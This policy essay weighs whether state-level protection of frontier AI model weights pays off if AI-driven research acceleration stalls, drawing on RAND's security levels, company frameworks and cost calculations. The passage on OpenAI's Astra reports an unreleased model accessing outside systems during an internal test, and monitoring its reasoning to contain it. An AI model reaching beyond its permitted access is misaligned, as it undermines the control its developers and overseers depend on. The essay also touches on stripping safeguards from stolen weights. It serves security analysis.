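# Is Securing Frontier AI Model Weights Worthwhile if AI Research Automation Stalls?

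## Model weights, security levels and what a stall would mean

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that a training program adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. What the finished model can do depends on these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. Weight security is the effort to prevent others from obtaining a copy. AI companies, governments and research institutes have argued for several years about how strong it should be. Many calls for the strongest protection rest on the fear that a rival, most likely a state, will steal a model that can do AI research and use it to race ahead.

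If AI never speeds up AI research by that much, the fear is unfounded, but the models are still valuable, and dangerous in some hands. Some people would still protect them against states. Others would raise security only as particular dangerous capabilities appear, or would spend the effort on something else.

### What a thief gets

Most of the cost of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, comes before anyone uses it. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation whose scale of weight security the field now widely uses, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. According to RAND,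 the only other thing they need besides chips is the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and an attacker may be able to work it out from the weights.

A stolen copy of a model's weights can do everything the original can, because it contains the same numbers. The owner still has the original, so they may not notice the theft, and they cannot take the copy back. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The weights don't include the training data, the code or the researchers who know what to try next, so they give a thief no particular help with next year's model unless the stolen model can do the research itself.

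Someone who uses a model through an account sends requests to the developer's computers and never has access to the weights. The developer can therefore train the model to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, look for suspicious patterns across many requests, and close accounts. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's digest of the company's own document, Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach any weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut them off by cancelling a key, because they could have run the model on other machines without the developer's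 filters and monitoring, and trained it further to remove its refusals.

Someone with an account can copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training another model on its outputs. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to attack a model. But distillation produces only an imitation of the stronger model, and the developer has some chance of spotting the attempt.

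### RAND's five security levels

To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and listed 38 ways to gain access to weights. These range from guessing passwords to military takeover, and include bribing staff and placing an agent in a job. RAND then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and defined one security level (SL) to match each class.

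| Level | Attacker a system at this level should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
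| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in the kind of operation a top state can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations such a state puts first |

The security levels rise in uneven steps. SL2 is mostly good ordinary practice applied without gaps. It does not cover insiders (employees, contractors or partners who could use their legitimate access to steal or misuse a model), even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers insiders and also requires defenders to assume that attackers have access, or know of software flaws, that nobody expected.

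At SL4 and SL5, which together make up state-level protection, the attackers are governments that hold stocks of undisclosed flaws and have methods that may be years ahead of public knowledge. RAND judged eight of the 38 attack methods feasible for states but infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker, so those eight matter only at these levels. Software assurances no longer suffice at the critical points, and the defender has to build protection into hardware. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies and less freedom for a company to use its own models.

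RAND's experts agreed about the lowest security levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that one could plausibly claim thwarts most such operations. Even a company that had put every SL5 measure in place would have no guarantee of stopping them.

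### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. The fullest account is *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies as a whole, not to any particular model. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

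The objection has some force, because much of what separates SL3 from SL2, such as who may touch the weights and how closely the company watches them, is hard to see from outside. But it bears only on whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below SL3, and Anthropic itself has conceded the larger point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. The blogger's digest and Faisal both relate that Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of these protections. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar for protecting against these attackers.

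ASL-3 and SL3 belong to different scales, despite their similar names. RAND's SL3 covers disgruntled employees, so a programme that excludes sophisticated insiders may well fall a little short of it, which fits the phrase "at or just below". When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed the weight protections at non-state attackers, and it described the same limits fifteen months and several much stronger models later.

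Anthropic lists ten controls within those limits. They include hardware security keys, approval by two people for access to weights, and caps on outgoing bandwidth, which make moving a file of several terabytes slow and conspicuous. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten. It also expects protecting weights to get harder for three reasons, none of which requires AI to automate AI research: new data centres come online at providers whose security varies, attackers gain from more capable models faster than defences mature, and theft becomes relatively more attractive as developers close legitimate routes with stricter customer checks or obstacles to distillation.

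Companies have begun to respond. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies are still doing far less than their own statements about the risks call for. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she wants the government to require more of them.

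No one has publicly confirmed that an outside attacker has stolen a leading developer's closed weights. The International AI Safety Report, an international expert panel's review for governments, found no such case as of December 2025. The 2026 incidents and reviews described here add warnings of vulnerability and one misused access key, but no stolen model. The LLaMA and Mistral cases differ because the developers had already given copies to outsiders.

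The absence of confirmed cases is decent evidence that no criminal has stolen a frontier model and put it up for sale or download, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence agency has stolen one. A state that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew about.

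### The stolen automated researcher

Thieves of industrial secrets usually get one generation of a product while the victim goes on to make the next. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and engineers well enough to speed up AI progress, would change that, because a stolen model could also do the work of developing its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes how an authoritarian regime with a self-reinforcing lead in AI might turn it into sudden advantages in war, surveillance and technology generally (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The argument for the strongest security applies the same reasoning to theft, holding that if a model makes a lead self-reinforcing, whoever steals the model gains the lead too.

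The size of the effect would depend on how much faster progress becomes, and Anthropic has proposed a way to measure that. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets a threshold that a developer crosses if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A developer can also cross it if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

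Anthropic measures progress by "effective scaleup", the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in how efficiently algorithms use it. If each grows threefold in a year, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, for an effective scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81. The baseline must be the fastest progress Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

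This is a harder test than doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic stresses. Suppose automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew ninefold in a year, while computing power kept growing threefold. The total scaleup that year would be 27-fold, which equals a year and a half of ordinary progress and falls well short of the threshold.

Stealing an automated researcher can erase both a developer's existing lead and the far larger lead that automation would have created. On the same numbers, a developer one ordinary year ahead of a rival has a ninefold lead. If both advance at the ordinary rate, the gap stays ninefold. If only the developer doubles its rate, the gap grows to 81-fold after one year and 729-fold after two. But if the rival steals the automated researcher at the outset, the gap closes at once, and if the rival has as many chips as the developer,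 it also advances 81-fold a year and never falls behind again.

Without the acceleration, the same theft gives the rival a model one year better than its own, and a year later its own programme has caught up with what it stole. The sums leave out a good deal. A rival with fewer chips would get less from an automated researcher, and a stolen model might teach its new owner something even in an ordinary year. Still, the difference between a loss that grows and a loss that expires explains why automated research became the chief reason for demanding SL5. A state that believed one theft could settle the race would make that theft a top priority, and top-priority operations by the most capable states are exactly the class of attack that SL5 addresses. (For its own threshold Anthropic recommends something nearer SL4 across the industry, and plans exploratory research into stronger protection.)

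### What a stall would mean

In a stall, AI continues to assist AI research but does not sharply raise the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's terms, automation never brings about the doubling. This could happen even if the models did everything the human staff now does, because chips, or experiments that take months to run, could hold progress to roughly its old pace.

The argument for SL5 weakens gradually as the acceleration shrinks, and part of it holds even for a modest speed-up. If a developer reached 27-fold a year, short of a full doubling, while its rival stayed at ninefold, a ninefold gap between them would grow to 81-fold in two years, compared with 729-fold under a full doubling. Anthropic calls the doubling a potential early warning. It worries most about an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within one year, which would fit about three to ten and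 a half years of progress at the ninefold baseline into one.

"Stall" can also cover different futures, some of which raise the value of security while others lower it. In one, progress continues on its present trend. Models would keep gaining abilities, including dangerous ones, and a stolen copy would go out of date about as fast as it does today.

Overall progress may instead slow because money, chips or ideas run short, or because developers choose to wait. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had put off its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027. A slowdown could raise or lower the value of a stolen model. The copy stays close to the frontier for longer, but rivals who have not slowed down will catch up sooner and have less reason to steal.

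The remaining possibility is late acceleration, in which the world looks like one of the other two cases for some years before the doubling arrives. Security built during those years would be useful mostly at the end of them, but RAND warns that some of the measures for the highest level may take years to put in place. Someone who is confident of a stall this year but unsure about 2030 therefore faces a different decision from someone who expects a permanent stall.

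These futures are hard to tell apart as they happen. AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. In August 2026, by Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic held that AI was speeding up AI progress, though by less than a factor of two. Its best unreleased model, known as Model 2, scored 62.8% on an internal test of finding the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic sets the threshold for a model that could replace its research staff at 85%. But Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quoted the company as less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability. The assessment also covers only the period up to 15 July. A stall is thus a hypothesis about where the trend will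 level off and does not describe December 2026. Mowshowitz already thinks that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

### How to judge a security step

Whatever the future, one calculation applies to any proposed measure, whether a bandwidth cap or a fully isolated data centre:

value of the step = (fall in the chance of theft) × (harm the thief could do beyond what other routes already allow) − (cost of the step)

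Suppose, using invented figures, that a measure cuts a particular group's yearly chance of stealing the weights from 10% to 4%, and that the theft would let the group do $5 billion of harm it could not otherwise do. The measure is then worth $300 million a year before costs. If the group could soon download a model nearly as good, the extra harm from theft might fall to $500 million, and the measure would be worth $30 million a year.

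A stall mainly affects the middle term, because it removes the compounding lead and leaves only the other uses a thief might have for the model. It also affects the first term, because a state will spend less on stealing weights that are worth less to it, and a cheaper defence may then be enough to stop it. The cost term includes lost research time as well as money. Each attacker needs a separate estimate, because a criminal group, a rival state and a disgruntled engineer differ in how likely they are to succeed, what they want the weights for, and what they could get without them.

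"Other routes" has to include other companies. If two developers have equally capable models and one guards its weights less well, a thief will target that one. The better-guarded company's extra spending then prevents very little harm until its competitor's security catches up.

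## The case that protection against states still pays

Supporters of state-level protection have reasons for it besides the fear of a compounding lead. They think these reasons justify keeping foreign governments away from frontier weights even in a stall, and that the chance of the stall ending justifies preparing for more. Their case has four premises:

1. Whoever holds the weights can strip out the safeguards, and a government that does so faces no legal or commercial restraint.
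2. Nobody can undo a theft.
3. Weights concentrate a large investment in one file, which a company can guard.
4. None of this requires AI to speed up AI research.

### What a state gains and a developer loses

Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) treats the loss of the safeguards as much worse than the loss of intellectual property, because the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. Lisa Thiergart leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, which works out how AI companies could reach SL5. A foreign intelligence service could use a model with its refusals removed without risking the lawsuits and lost customers that a company selling one would face. It might still hold back for fear of retaliation or of revealing that it has the model, but that fear discourages a destructive attack more than it discourages quiet work such as searching for software flaws.

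A stolen model might also help a state break codes. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The agency also said that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. American officials did not consider the threat immediate or widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report. Still, a spy agency that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them in secret, and it would want to even if the model could not do AI research.

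The second premise matters because a company that spends too much on security can relax its rules the next year, but it cannot get stolen weights back. The thief can keep improving the copy with further training and better tools, and may also lose it to someone else. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, so a model stolen by a state could end up with criminals. The Foresight Institute's profile page *Lisa Thiergart* lists the spread of unsafe models to malicious states and other groups as one of the Task Force's main concerns. However, a stolen model is worth little once anyone can download one as good.

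Weights are also unusually easy to guard for something so valuable. The size of the file helps, and RAND points out that most people who work with a model never need to read the weights, so a company can give them an interface that resists copying. A later RAND report contrasts weights with algorithmic insights, which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Those insights are valuable too. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. But a rival who steals them still has to gather data and pay for a training run.

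In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepts that stopping a sophisticated state is very hard. He rejects the view that it is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile, and he singles out weights as a good thing to protect. Calling the weights "one file" is a simplification, because a company with many customers runs copies of its model in many data centres, and each copy needs guarding.

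These premises would equally support keeping criminals out, which SL3 is supposed to do. To justify SL4, its supporters also have to show that governments would bother to steal a model during a stall. RAND gives one reason to think they would. A state can reuse the tools and staff it already has, so one more operation costs it comparatively little, even though outsiders often judge an attack by the cost of developing it from nothing. A frontier model could easily justify one of a leading state's standard operations, the kind that SL4 addresses.

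SL5 is harder to justify this way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a technical standard, describes attackers equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, roughly what Brundage says the Stuxnet attack reportedly cost. A primary reason the draft gives for defending against such rare operations is that a company may be approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart's 2025 argument that security would still matter if China caught up also depends on automation. In that case, Thiergart argued, each side would have a strong incentive to sabotage the other just as automated research took off. If the stall were certain to last, the case for SL5 would require that the weights offer attackers something else as valuable, perhaps in codebreaking. SL5's supporters mostly argue instead that nobody can be certain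 the stall would last.

### Why SL5 has to start years ahead

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but it does not ask them to operate at that level today. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the project by its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the time as three to six months and calls the goal "optionality". The Task Force was founded in March 2025 and brings together about 100 security engineers and other specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators, along with a separate group of security executives.

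Most of the work has to come before that decision. Thiergart and colleagues devote the first version of their standard to the measures that take longest, which they say a company cannot add at short notice:

- **Facilities.** Anyone working on the protected network would have to do so inside rooms built to the rules that the US government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Shielding against stray radio signals goes into the walls during construction.
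- **Hardware.** The chips must protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip itself. Commercial chips do not yet do all of this. Chipmakers need years to develop such features, and a company that waits until a design is finished has lost its chance to influence it.
- **Staff.** A company needs a vetting and monitoring programme with several grades of access. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the industry, which also employs many foreign engineers it could not replace, so companies would have to build much of the system themselves.

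Estimates of the total time vary. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a summary of a talk, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. *When the world's at stake* (2025), an essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks, contrasts the years needed for secure data centres and supply chains with the months in which models improve. RAND normally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next. If a company may have to climb several levels within a few years, however, RAND advises it to identify the slowest measures and start them early. In a proposal published by the American think tank IFP, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the scale, has since called for a national programme to develop SL5. This programme too would give government and industry the option of using that level. Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data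 centres with AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

The most disruptive changes would presumably come in the last six months, such as moving work onto a network with no outside connections and sharply reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. A company can therefore pay for the buildings and chips years before it has to accept lower productivity.

That separation is especially important in a stall, because operating at SL5 throughout one could be ruinous, while preparing for it need not be. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company close to automating research to earn more and more of its value from internal research, and less from selling access to the model, so isolating its best model would cost it relatively little. In a stall, customers would still be the main source of revenue, and Thiergart has asked whether a company operating at SL5 could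 serve them at all.

### Insurance against the end of a stall

Preparation works like insurance, because the company pays now to reduce a loss that may never come. As an example with invented figures, suppose AI research automation has stalled and a company sees a 10% chance that acceleration will begin within five years. Suppose also that preparing for SL5 costs $2 billion and the preparations stay useful for those five years.

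If acceleration begins and the company has not prepared, it needs three years to build its defences. At the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's threshold, that is six years' worth of ordinary progress. The chance that a state steals an automated researcher in the meantime is 40%. A prepared company needs only six months, which lowers the chance to 10%. If the theft would do $200 billion of harm, the value of preparing is:

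10% × (40% − 10%) × $200 billion = $6 billion

This is three times the premium. Preparation breaks even when the chance of acceleration is about 3.3%, and below that the company would do better to wait. The cost of operating at SL5 has little effect on the comparison, because the company would have to pay it after the acceleration began whether it had prepared or waited.

The result changes if the company counts only its own losses. Most of the harm from a stolen automated researcher would fall on other people, so suppose the company itself would lose $10 billion.

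| Chance of acceleration within five years | Expected loss avoided, all harm | Expected loss avoided, company's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.2 billion | $60 million |
| 10% | $6 billion | $300 million |
| 30% | $18 billion | $900 million |

On these numbers, society should want the $2 billion spent at 10% or 30%, but the company would refuse to spend it at any level in the table. War on the Rocks reports that AI companies and others who favour light regulation hold the opposite view, that developers already have strong incentives to prevent both technical catastrophes and Chinese domination. Developers do have some incentive, but a company can want to avoid a disaster and still spend too little on preventing it, particularly if its competitors spend nothing.

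### What former officials want

Anne Neuberger, a former head of intelligence operations at the NSA, calls for stricter requirements because the companies' spending on security falls short of their warnings. Comparing the two is a fair way to test whether the companies are consistent, but it would not persuade someone who thinks they exaggerate the risk.

Brianna Rosen, who leads research on AI security at Oxford, bases her demands on what China can do. According to Mehta, she wants companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access to sensitive information. She accepts that this could slow model development. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which companies cannot buy.

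Rosen made more detailed proposals in *After Mythos*, a memo she co-wrote in May 2026 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It recommends government research on tamper-resistant hardware and on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. It also recommends that the NSA extend an existing partnership to AI developers and their data centres, to offer them optional help detecting attacks. The memo also proposes a small trial of running models under advanced security, to test its feasibility and cost. The trial would be useful even to sceptics of SL5, because nobody yet has a reliable figure for the extra cost.

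In July 2026, other former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's attempts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). None of these reported reasons for protection depends on automated research. Neuberger and Rosen were also speaking about companies rated at or just below SL3, so much of what they want would be worth doing long before the argument about SL5 is settled.

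### When the insurance is worth buying

The main objection to the insurance argument is that it can justify almost any expense if the imagined disaster is large enough. Insurance is worth buying only if the chance that acceleration resumes is not tiny and the premium is affordable. In late 2026, an estimate below 3% over five years would be hard to defend, because AI already speeds up research somewhat and Anthropic has become less confident that its tests would reveal a larger effect. After a decade without acceleration, a very low estimate would be more reasonable. The preparations would also become outdated, so a company that replaced them every five years would pay the $2 billion premium four times in a twenty-year stall.

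Preparing could cost far more than in the example. At $10 billion, the break-even chance of acceleration rises from 3.3% to about 17%. The preparations also might not work. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether private companies can vet staff well enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. If SL5 lowered the chance of theft only from 40% to 35%, preparing would be worth $1 billion at the original 10% chance of acceleration, half the example's $2 billion cost.

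A company must also activate SL5 in time. At Anthropic's doubled rate, a year's worth of ordinary progress would happen during the six months it takes to activate SL5, and more would happen if the company were slow to recognise the acceleration. The option to activate SL5 is therefore worth much more to a company that has decided in advance what evidence would make it act.

SL4 can be worthwhile even if the stall continues, but its value during the stall depends on how much more harm a stolen model enables than open-weight models (which anyone can download), what advantage it gives a state, and how soon it becomes outdated. The IAPS memo put China's AI developers seven to eight months behind the American frontier in May 2026. If that gap persisted through a stall, stealing a model would give China its capabilities less than a year sooner than waiting for its own developers to match it.

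## The case for raising security only as dangerous capabilities appear

The harm a thief could do with a stolen model depends on what the model can do. On the middle view, a company should therefore protect each model according to its abilities, and raise security when a new model is dangerous enough to justify it. Guarding a harmless model against foreign intelligence services would waste money and research time.

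Leading developers have built this idea into their safety policies. Each company names certain dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and specifies the protection a model needs once it has them. The policies can therefore show how far the case for security depends on automated AI research. The companies' own reasoning still supports any protection triggered by capabilities unrelated to such research, even if automation stalls.

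### Three policies without their research triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The upper one concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. At the upper threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the same level it recommends for automated research.

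Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL3 or SL4 only for AI research capabilities. For models that could help with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks and staff who search for intruders around the clock. Earlier versions recommended plain SL2 for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute.

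OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. At High, OpenAI requires a list of security controls rather than a level on RAND's scale. The controls include strict limits on access, several layers of defence and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet worked out which controls would be enough at Critical, so it promised to halt further development of any model that reached that threshold until it had.

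| Company | Trigger | Weight security | Left after striking out AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Its own plan: current ASL-3 protections or better. For the industry: precautions against opportunistic theft | Yes |
| Anthropic | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Its own plan: at least ASL-3. For the industry: roughly SL4 | Yes |
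| Anthropic | Automated research | Its own plan: exploratory security projects. For the industry: roughly SL4 | No |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Level 2+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | No |
| Google DeepMind | Full automation of its AI research teams | SL4 | No |
| OpenAI | High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity | OpenAI's High controls | Yes |
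| OpenAI | Critical in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity | Halt until OpenAI has set a standard | Yes |
| OpenAI | High in self-improvement | OpenAI's High controls | No |
| OpenAI | Critical in self-improvement | Halt until OpenAI has set a standard | No |

Without the triggers for AI research automation, Google DeepMind's highest recommendation falls from SL4 to level 2+, while Anthropic's stays at roughly SL4. OpenAI keeps its strictest requirement in two of three areas, but that requirement is a promise to halt, which does not show how much security the company would eventually consider sufficient.

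Removing all of these triggers assumes slightly more than a stall. Models could become able to replace a company's researchers without progress speeding up, and that ability alone would cross Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's higher one. Anthropic's definition of automated research also covers energy, robotics and weapons development, although for now the company tests only for AI research. The theft of a model that could automate weapons development would be dangerous even if AI research had stalled.

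Anthropic said in July 2026 that one kind of stall would not meet its threshold of dramatic acceleration. In this kind, AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it by as much, so the overall pace of progress stays the same.

### Why the companies disagree about misuse

Google DeepMind and Anthropic focus on different potential thieves. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons have few resources and are unlikely to match a major criminal group's ability to steal weights. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes.

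Without state backing, even such a team could not mount the kind of operation that SL4 is meant to stop. Anthropic allows for this by basing the security level on the strongest plausible attackers that no credible safety regime restrains. Google DeepMind's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that whoever misuses the model also stole it. A capable state could steal the weights and then lose them to a weaker group.

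At the lower biological threshold, theft of the weights may be less of a danger than a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it said its main concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this.

The companies differ most over hacking. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it thinks automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage, so it does not consider security costlier than level 2+ justified. OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches its Critical level. Anthropic has no cyber threshold and so specifies no response. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, notes that the company removed its references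 to cyber operations in February 2026 without giving a reason, and suggests that Anthropic may consider a cyber catastrophe unlikely.

### The triggers that models have already met

One company has already tightened its security because a model might have had dangerous cyber capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It strengthened the protection and encryption of weights, restricted network access, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. This pause was narrower than the halt OpenAI had promised, although the company was still assessing the model.

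By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

The episode shows that a company will strengthen its security because of a capability other than AI research. But OpenAI was also trying to stop its own models from getting out. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites both Astra's early results and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that incident, an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra accessed outside systems during an internal test. Some of the new measures, such as closer monitoring of a model's reasoning,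 help more with containing models than with preventing theft.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Even so, the security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December put OpenAI at or just below SL3. Whatever standard the company has adopted for a Critical model, it does not appear to include protection against states.

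In May, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was preparing a new version.

Anthropic judges that its models have not met the trigger that would call for SL4 in a stall. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached the lower biological threshold. In November, the company judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

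### From commitment to recommendation

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause if a model needed SL4 and the company could not provide it. Williams and Freund point out that the policy had escape clauses. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts from the protections it already has and presents SL4 as something the whole industry should adopt.

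Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each company would be safer if all of them acted but loses by acting alone. It argues that if one developer stopped to build better defences while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

To see how this applies to theft, suppose three companies have equally capable models, and a state tries to steal from all of them each year. In this example, which uses invented figures, the state has a 30% chance of success against a company at SL3 and a 5% chance against one at SL4, and the outcomes are independent.

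| Companies at SL4 | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.7³ = 66% |
| One | 1 − 0.95 × 0.7² = 53% |
| Two | 1 − 0.95² × 0.7 = 37% |
| All three | 1 − 0.95³ = 14% |

The first company to improve its security lowers the risk by about 12 percentage points, and the last lowers it by about 23. Anthropic is right that SL4 achieves much more when everyone adopts it, but the example doesn't show that acting alone is pointless, because the first company still reduces the risk. Anthropic's stronger argument is that a company acting alone would fall behind.

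Anthropic retained two conditional promises. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated research threshold. In a stall where no model crosses it, neither promise takes effect, and SL4 for novel biological weapons remains only advice. Anthropic would still make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protection if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but would not necessarily delay anything.

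Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also objected that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to find that its models had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that one had could have forced the company to stop work. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure to make them.

Karnofsky also considered the security goal unrealistic. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build protection against states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. A pause would not necessarily persuade anyone else to stop, because a company may become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous.

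Williams and Freund accept much of this, including the collective action problem, and think it better for Anthropic to admit the limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other developers will weaken their own policies without adopting Anthropic's new public risk reports. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it has, and that it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

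A minimum budget would suit the middle view because it would commit Anthropic to work towards better security without requiring it to stop if competitors did not follow.

### Why weights could still come first

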